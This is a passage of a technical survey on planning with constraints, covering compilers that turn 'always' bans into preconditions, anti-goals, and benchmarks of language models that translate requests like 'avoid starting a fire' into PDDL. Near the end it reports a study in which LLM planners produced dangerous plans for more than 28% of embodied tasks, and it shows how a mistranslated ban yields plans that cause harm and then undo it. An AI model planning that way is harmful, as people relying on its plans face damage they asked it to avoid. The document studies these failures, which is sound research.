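TCORE's translation of this constraint is less intuitive. The ignite action is unchanged, but extinguish gets a new precondition that every state so far has had a fire. If the agent lights a fire in a house that wasn't burning, it can therefore never put it out. No valid plan lights such a fire, but the planner detects the problem only after exploring that action, whereas under "always" the agent can't light a fire at all.

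If the only goal is "not p", adding this constraint never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. It also never raises the lowest plan cost, as long as no action has a negative cost. The truncated plan from the coffee example always satisfies the constraint, because p is false only in its last state.

With other goals, allowing the goal condition to be true in only one stretch can rule out every plan. To clear block B, the hand has to pick up A and put it down, so "not holding A" is true in two stretches. The medal plan, the practice fire and the campfire fail for the same reason. The faulty floor task, where the file lists the floor as neither clean nor dirty, also has no plan under this rule. In that case, having no plan is an improvement, because it alerts the modeller to the mistake.

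### Making the ban a preference

A constraint in PDDL3 can also be soft. The modeller gives it a name and a penalty, and the planner may break it if the resulting plan is better overall. If lighting a fire costs i, putting it out costs e and a medal is worth r, the medal is worth seeking when r > i + e. A soft "always no fire" constraint with penalty w changes this condition to r > i + e + w.

This works only if there is no fire at the start. Gerevini and Long count a soft constraint as either satisfied or violated. A fire in the initial state already violates "always no fire", so the agent incurs the penalty w whatever it does, and further fires don't increase it. A soft version of the single-stretch constraint wouldn't have this problem, because an initial fire alone doesn't violate it.

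With several rooms, the modeller also has to be careful about how penalties are counted. A single preference that no room ever burns adds one penalty if any room burns, however many do, while a separate preference for each room adds one penalty for every room that burns. In PDDL3, the two differ only in whether `preference` comes before or after `forall`.

### TCORE on 416 problems

Forbidding a condition makes a problem harder to write and could also make it much harder to solve. Bonassi and colleagues tested this on 416 problems from five domains of the fifth International Planning Competition. The original problems had only soft constraints, so they ran several planners on each one and took up to five of the resulting plans. They then turned all the preferences that a plan satisfied into hard constraints, so every new problem had a solution.

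They compared TCORE with two other compilers, LTL-E and LTL-P, and with three planners that support PDDL3 constraints directly. The two compilers accept a richer language for conditions over time and translate them through automata, which are small machines that track how much of a condition the plan has met. LAMA solved the translated problems for all three compilers. Each system had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem, and solved this many:

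| System | All 416 | Rover (of 94) | TPP (of 98) | Trucks (of 79) | Openstack (of 90) | Storage (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCORE | 311 | 92 | 22 | 78 | 88 | 31 |
| LTL-E | 235 | 35 | 58 | 41 | 78 | 23 |
| OPTIC | 228 | 33 | 9 | 67 | 89 | 30 |
| MIPS-XXL | 143 | 11 | 1 | 29 | 89 | 13 |
| SGPlan | 50 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 14 |
| LTL-P | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

TCORE solved about three quarters of the problems, well ahead of the others, but much of its lead over LTL-E comes from the Rover domain. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on problems both solved, because it didn't have to translate anything first. The planners that support constraints directly did worse when constraints required intermediate goals, and better when the plan only had to avoid violating a constraint. A ban on fire is the second kind, so the totals may overstate TCORE's advantage for bans alone.

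TCORE's result in TPP is weak because it has to ground the actions before translating, which means filling in each action with every suitable combination of objects. An action that takes three objects has a million such versions if there are 100 objects to choose from. On several TPP problems, TCORE never finished grounding.

### Compilers that don't fill in the objects first

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, present two compilers that avoid grounding. ("Lifted" means that actions keep their variables.) LiftedTCORE regresses conditions through actions with variables. Suppose ignite(r) starts a fire in room r, and only the kitchen must never burn. Regression gives

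R(fire in kitchen, ignite(r)) = (r = kitchen) ∨ fire in kitchen

so the new precondition is that r isn't the kitchen and that the kitchen isn't burning. One change to one action covers every room, however many there are.

The other compiler, LCC, avoids regression by letting an action break the constraint and then blocking every later action. For "always no fire", it gives every action the precondition "not fire". The agent can still light a fire, but after that it can't do anything, not even extinguish it. LCC also adds a final action with the same precondition, so that a plan can't end by breaking the constraint.

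Mantenoglou and colleagues built 280 problems in seven domains from the 2023 competition and again used LAMA to solve them. LAMA solved 246 of them with LCC, 245 with TCORE, 238 with LiftedTCORE, and 158 with LTL-C, an older lifted compiler. But LTL-C couldn't handle two of the domains. In the other five, LAMA solved 173 problems each with LCC and TCORE, 165 with LiftedTCORE, and 158 with LTL-C.

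The lifted compilers therefore solved about as many problems as TCORE, but their translations were far smaller. On problems whose constraints named specific objects, the averages were:

| | LiftedTCORE | LCC | TCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 7 | 8 | about 21,000 |
| Effects | 58 | 63 | about 95,000 |
| Translation time | 0.023 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

LCC's simplicity makes the search less efficient, because the planner detects a violation one step late. LiftedTCORE was faster overall on 161 of the 234 problems that both solved.

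The results are very different when there are many constraints. The 2021 problems can have hundreds, and a lifted compiler may have to add a condition to the same few actions for each one. In the three domains from that set on which all four compilers ran, TCORE led to solutions for 194 of 271 problems, LTL-C for 137, LCC for 49 and LiftedTCORE for 39. LAMA often ran out of memory on the lifted translations before it began to search.

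### Letting the agent break the rule and lose a token

In *When Automata Meet Streams*, Zaman and Neary (2026) had a different reason to avoid grounding. They work on robots whose planners generate new objects during the search, such as ways to grip a block or paths for an arm, so nobody can list all the objects in advance.

Their compiler, SAM-TD, doesn't block a forbidden action. It adds a fact called Valid to the initial state and to the goal. An action that breaks a constraint deletes Valid, and no action can add it back. For "always no fire", lighting a fire then putting it out would go like this:

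| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {water, matches, Valid} |
| After ignite | {fire, water, matches} |
| After extinguish | {water, matches} |

Like the medal, Valid records what happened along the way, so a goal about the last state alone is enough.

The planner abandons a branch right after the fire starts. Starting the fire deletes Valid, which the goal requires and no action adds, so the estimated distance to the goal becomes infinite. This works even with estimates that ignore delete effects, although they usually miss negative consequences.

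Zaman and Neary also tried a version that blocks violations with preconditions. In two of their three robot environments, it ran out of time with only a few constraints. In the third, it ran out of memory at 15 constraints, before planning began. An action can often avoid a violation in several ways, and Fast Downward makes a separate copy of the action for each combination of these ways, as it does with negated preconditions. With two ways per constraint, 15 constraints can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 copies of one action.

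On 30 ordinary PDDL3 problems without generated objects, SAM-TD, TCORE and two other compilers each led to solutions for all 30, while Mantenoglou and colleagues' lifted compilers each led to solutions for 22. The 30 problems were six tasks, each with five different numbers of constraints, so they are a much narrower test than the 416 problems. On the 11 problems that every method solved, LCC was the fastest, averaging 1.15 seconds, followed by SAM-TD at 1.88 and TCORE at 2.16.

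### Avoidance as a separate kind of goal

In PDDL3, "make it false" and "never let it be true" are different conditions on the same sequence of states. Xu (2026) argues in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that some reasoning systems need two different kinds of goal. The argument concerns Non-Axiomatic Logic, which is meant for systems with limited knowledge and computing power. Each belief in this logic has a frequency, the share of the evidence in its favor, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence, rather than being simply true or false.

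Developers have often expressed "avoid G" in this logic as the goal "not G". Xu shows how this can go wrong with an example about a light and a button. The system has two beliefs and a goal:

- If the light is on and the system presses the button, it gets hurt (frequency 0.7).
- If the system presses the button, it doesn't get hurt (frequency 0.9).
- The goal is "not hurt".

A sensible system would not press the button when the light is on, and would have no reason to press it when the light is off. But pressing usually leads to "not hurt", so a system that reasons backward from the goal treats pressing as a way to achieve it. That system presses the button when the light is off, and may also press it when the light is on, because 0.9 is higher than 0.7.

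This resembles the fire plan in that both come from reasoning backward from a negated goal to a pointless or harmful action. But extinguish does remove a fire, and the planner lights one only because extinguish requires it. Pressing the button doesn't remove any harm, and the system doesn't get hurt on purpose in order to stop being hurt. It usually isn't hurt after pressing the button because it usually wouldn't have been hurt anyway, so the mistake is to treat something that often follows an action as its result.

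In a correct STRIPS model, pressing the button wouldn't delete "hurt", so regression would never choose it to achieve the goal "not hurt". The outcomes also differ, since lighting a fire and putting it out reliably ends without a fire, while pressing the button under the light often ends with the system getting hurt.

Xu solves this by adding anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If being hurt is an anti-goal and pressing the button leads to being hurt, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The belief that pressing is usually followed by "not hurt" no longer gives the system a reason to press. To act to prevent an event, the system needs evidence that the event happens without the action and doesn't happen with it.

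In the fire example, an anti-goal of "fire" would count against ignite, because ignite leads to fire. The anti-goal is closer to "always no fire" than to the final goal "not fire". But it isn't an absolute ban, since the logic weighs evidence for and against each action, and a fire at the start doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

Xu tested the idea in four small simulations, in which a system had to press a button to get food, not press it to avoid being hurt, press it to avoid being hurt, or not press it to get food. The system tried actions at random for 80 cycles, then followed its own conclusions for another 80, and reached the expected decision in all four simulations. But none of them included the two conflicting beliefs from the light-and-button example, or an action that could remove an event only after the system had caused it.

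## When a language model writes the goal

People wrote almost all the planning files described so far, but a language model can write them too. The user types a request in English, the model turns it into PDDL, and a classical planner searches for a plan. Researchers call a model in this role a formalizer, to distinguish it from a model that writes the plan itself.

The planner sees only the file the language model writes, so a plan can be valid for that file but not what the user wanted. If the model translates "avoid a fire" into the goal "not fire", the planner may light a fire and then put it out, because the goal only has to hold at the end of the plan.

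### Three translations of "avoid"

Suppose a user tells a workshop robot, "Get the parts, and avoid starting a fire." The parts are in a wooden crate with a screwed-down lid. There is no fire at the start, and the robot has water and matches. It can ignite and extinguish fires as before, at a cost of 1 each, and it has three ways into the crate:

| Action | Cost | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
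| unscrew | 10 | nothing | parts |
| torch | 1 | nothing | parts, fire |
| burn open | 1 | fire | parts |

The model could write the second half of the request as a negated final goal:

```
(:goal (and (parts) (not (fire))))
```

It could also write an always constraint:

```
(:constraints (always (not (fire))))
(:goal (parts))
```

Or it could change the action that lights fires, using a new fact in the initial state to block it:

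```
(:action ignite
  :precondition (and (matches) (not (fire)) (not (fires-banned)))
  :effect (fire))

(:init (water) (matches) (fires-banned))
(:goal (parts))
```

The three translations allow different plans:

| Plan | Cost | Negated final goal | Always constraint | Changed ignite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch | 1 | no | no | yes |
| torch, extinguish | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| ignite, burn open, extinguish | 3 | yes | no | no |
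| unscrew | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

An optimal planner returns a different plan for each. The plan for the negated goal cuts the crate open with the torch and then puts out the fire. The plan for the always constraint unscrews the lid, which is what the user wanted. The plan for the changed action uses the torch and leaves the crate burning, because the language model blocked only one of the two actions that start fires.

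Removing redundant actions from the plan afterward doesn't fix the problem with the negated goal. Neither action is redundant, because the torch supplies the parts and extinguish puts out the fire that the torch started. The mistake is in the goal, which states something to avoid as something to achieve, as in Xu's example of the light and the button.

If the model also blocks the torch, the third translation, like the always constraint, leaves only "unscrew". It has an advantage if something is already burning at the start, because the robot can still open the crate without starting a fire. The always constraint would leave no plan, and the negated goal would require the robot to put the fire out, which the user didn't ask for. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes both kinds of failure in robot planning: rules too rigid for any plan to satisfy, and rules so loose that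 a plan can satisfy them while violating the user's intent.

The changed action also depends on the fact "fires-banned". If the model omits this fact from the initial state, it is false under the closed-world assumption, so the ban has no effect. The file is still valid PDDL, and the planner reports no error.

Researchers use more than one of these translations. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses PDDL3's constraints field to forbid ever placing a block on a fragile one. The benchmark described next handles a similar instruction, "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", by changing the stack action and adding a fact to the initial state. In the blocks world, stack is the only action that puts one block on another, so both methods work if the forbidden pair isn't stacked at the start.

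### One added sentence

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) measured how much one extra sentence lowers performance. They released their benchmark, CoPE, in October 2025 and later revised it. The newest models they tested, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from the end of 2025.

They used the blocks world and CoinCollector, a domain about finding a coin in a house. For each domain they wrote 100 constraints by hand, averaging about 16 words, and paired each with one problem. The constraints come in four kinds. In these examples, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is beside them, and the task is to swap red and blue:

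| Kind | What it restricts or changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| initial | the starting state | all three blocks start on the table |
| goal | the final state | all three blocks must end on the table |
| action | the order or choice of actions | after moving red, move yellow next |
| state | the states along the way | no stack may ever be more than one block high |

The last example leaves no plan, because the task itself requires a stack of two.

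The three translations of "avoid starting a fire" correspond to the last three kinds. The negated goal expresses a goal constraint, the changed action expresses an action constraint, and "always" expresses a state constraint. A model can therefore go wrong before it writes any PDDL, by choosing the wrong kind. Huang and colleagues label each sentence with its correct kind but don't report which kind the model's file expressed.

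These are the numbers of correct plans for the 100 blocks world problems, without and with the added sentence:

| Method | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model writes the plan | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 92 → 48 | 61 → 28 |
| model writes PDDL | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 | 65 → 39 | 16 → 16 |
| the same, with editing and error correction | 97 → 76 | 75 → 56 | 66 → 44 | 27 → 24 |
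| model writes PDDL3 | 95 → 58 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 39 | 35 → 12 |
| the same, with editing and error correction | 100 → 74 | 61 → 39 | 73 → 43 | 33 → 24 |

In the rows with editing, the model first wrote the files without the constraint, then edited them to add it, and had up to three tries to fix any errors the software reported. Huang and colleagues say the added sentence halved performance overall. Most entries in this table fall by a quarter to a half, but some other models fell further. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking went from 47 correct plans to 8 when it wrote the plans itself.

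Replacing all the names with meaningless ones made the constraints even harder to handle. Gemini-3-Flash wrote PDDL that led to correct plans for all 100 renamed problems without constraints, but for only 31 when constraints were added. Unlike a planner, a language model evidently uses names to work out how a constraint affects the PDDL file.

### Why PDDL3 didn't help

Huang and colleagues expected PDDL3 to do well on state constraints, but it did worst on them. They consider their evidence about the different kinds of constraint inconclusive. Across all constraints on the blocks world, writing PDDL3 without editing or correction did worse than ordinary PDDL for six of the seven model versions and matched it for the seventh.

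Many of the PDDL3 files had syntax errors or failed in TCORE, the compiler that turns constraints into preconditions. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models saw little PDDL3 in training. PDDL3 constraints also can't refer to actions, and a rule about the height of a stack needs facts that the original domain doesn't have.

Once the models had corrected the errors that the software reported, most of the remaining mistakes were about meaning. The most common mistake in PDDL3 was a missing or misused constraints section, and in ordinary PDDL it was a missing or incorrect fact needed to express the constraint. These mistakes are harder to notice than syntax errors because the planner may still return a plan. In the workshop example, if the constraints section were left out and nothing were added to the goal, the optimal plan would use the torch and leave the fire burning.

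Huang and colleagues checked each plan against files in which people had encoded the constraint correctly. A plan that broke a state constraint and later undid the damage would therefore fail, but it would be counted together with plans that failed for other reasons. A wrong translation can also lead to a correct plan by luck. For example, if unscrewing the lid were the optimal plan, a planner given the goal "not fire" would still produce a correct plan. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in 20 samples, found none, and called the rate negligible. But if the samples were random, finding none in 20 would still be compatible with a rate as high as about 14%.

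### Goals written by game testers

Models do much better when they only have to write an ordinary final goal. In September 2026, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood reported a test with 90 goals from eight domains, four of them modeled on video games, in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. Employees of their company wrote the goals, and those with no PDDL experience wrote more than half. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed in the given domain.

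The six models were from mid-2025, so they were already more than a year old. Each had one try per goal:

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal when none was possible (of 45) | Wrote no goal when one was possible (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

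The gap between the best and worst models is only three or four goals, so the ranking doesn't mean much.

The prompt accepted only a goal clause or a statement that the goal can't be expressed, so an always constraint wasn't an option. If "avoid starting a fire" means that there must never be a fire, the correct answer would have been that the goal can't be expressed, and "not fire" would have been an error of the kind in the third column. The six models made such errors in 18 of 270 attempts. The errors were more frequent before Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. A model with a less careful prompt may therefore be more likely to write a final goal for a request that can't be expressed as one.

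However, none of the goals printed in the paper uses the word "avoid", so the results don't show how the models would translate it. The closest is a request to check that going through a portal doesn't reduce the player's health, and the researchers classed that request as impossible to express.

The models also received a list of objects but not the initial state, because long problem files had made an earlier version less accurate. Without the initial state, a model can't tell whether a goal is already true. One tester wanted to check that healing works by finding and using a health kit. If the player starts at full health, the goal "full health" needs no actions and tests nothing. If the game allows only injured players to use a kit, the test has to injure the player first, so the tester would want the make-then-undo plan.

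### Checking and repairing the files

A second study from September 2026 asked models to write the whole problem file, including the initial state, for a given domain. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a file only if it passed all of these checks:

1. The file is correct PDDL.
2. It follows the domain's rules about objects and facts.
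3. A planner finds a plan.
4. VAL, the plan validator, accepts the plan.
5. A language model acting as a critic finds that the file matches the English description.

If a file failed, the model received feedback and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Afterward, the researchers compared the final files with reference files, ignoring differences in object names. They used 60 problems for each test. With one worked example in the prompt, the results were:

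| Model | Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium (classical) | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium (classical) | 98% | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | Planetarium (classical) | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | with time or numbers | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | with time or numbers | 97% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | with time or numbers | 100% | 22% |

A file can differ from the reference and still be right, so the last column understates how many were right. For Planetarium, a more lenient comparison tests whether two files mean the same thing even if they list different facts. All 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed without a worked example passed the five checks, but four weren't equivalent to the reference even by this test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these PDDL-writing tests, but newer models have since replaced both.

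Incomplete or inaccurate initial states were among the main errors. The model is explicitly prompted to include facts such as "arm empty", which is the same kind of fact as "hand empty" in the blocks world. In one set of problems about a robot with grippers, none of GPT-4.1-mini's files passed when it wasn't given a worked example, and the problems the critic reported most often included ones with facts about which grippers were free.

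A planner can expose a missing fact if no plan exists without it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem that omits a connection between two places. The truck can't move, the planner fails, and the feedback leads the model to add the connection. But if a file doesn't list a floor as either clean or dirty, the planner can still succeed by spilling something and mopping it up. VAL would accept that plan in Rosa and colleagues' setup, because they validate plans only against the generated file.

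Only the critic could then catch the mistake, and it isn't reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, all from the GPT-4.1-mini runs, and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of 17 faithful ones. Under its instructions, it should also lean toward acceptance when the other checks succeed, and should not object merely because the initial state and goal make some intermediate action necessary. A forced spill is such an action, so the critic has grounds to object only if the English description mentions the state of the floor.

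Comparing plans would be a better test. Jiang and colleagues solve both the generated problem and the reference problem, then compare the costs and actions of the two plans. That comparison would reveal a forced spill, but an ordinary user doesn't have a reference problem.

### What nobody seems to have counted

There seems to be no published study of how often language models translate "avoid" as a negated final goal, or how often a make-then-undo plan results. The closest figures come from translation into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time that has an "always" operator.

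In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, the newest from late 2025, translate 15 software requirements five times each. Of the 450 formulas, 18 (4%) lacked an expected operator such as "always" or "eventually". That count covers every kind of requirement, though, and the operator is harder to forget in linear temporal logic, which is built around such operators, than in PDDL, where an ordinary goal has none.

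They also tested a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the translations were correct, and a typical wrong one permitted the override in normal conditions without forbidding it in the two exceptions. The models also tended to create separate facts for opposites, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", instead of negating one. In PDDL, this would produce pairs like clean and dirty, with the same risk that the initial state lists neither.

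Automatic checks on formulas also miss many errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator based on Flan-T5, a much older model. A checker confirmed that 86% of the translator's formulas were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% meant the same as the reference formula.

Other studies skip the translation and have the model plan directly. In an example from *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), an agent must reach a red ball while a green door stays locked throughout. With this and two other constraints, the shortest plan has 14 actions instead of four. If the goal instead required the door to be locked only at the end, and the agent could lock doors again, it could unlock the green door, go through and relock it.

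*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on tasks whose dangers the models had to infer from context. Dangerous actions raise a counter that must be zero at the end, so cleaning up afterward doesn't make a plan safe. The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. These figures measure whether a model notices danger by itself, not whether it can translate an explicit "avoid".

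CoPE's public data would allow a first count. For each state constraint that forbids something, one could check whether the model's file expresses the ban only as a final goal, and whether the resulting plan breaks the ban before satisfying it in the last state.
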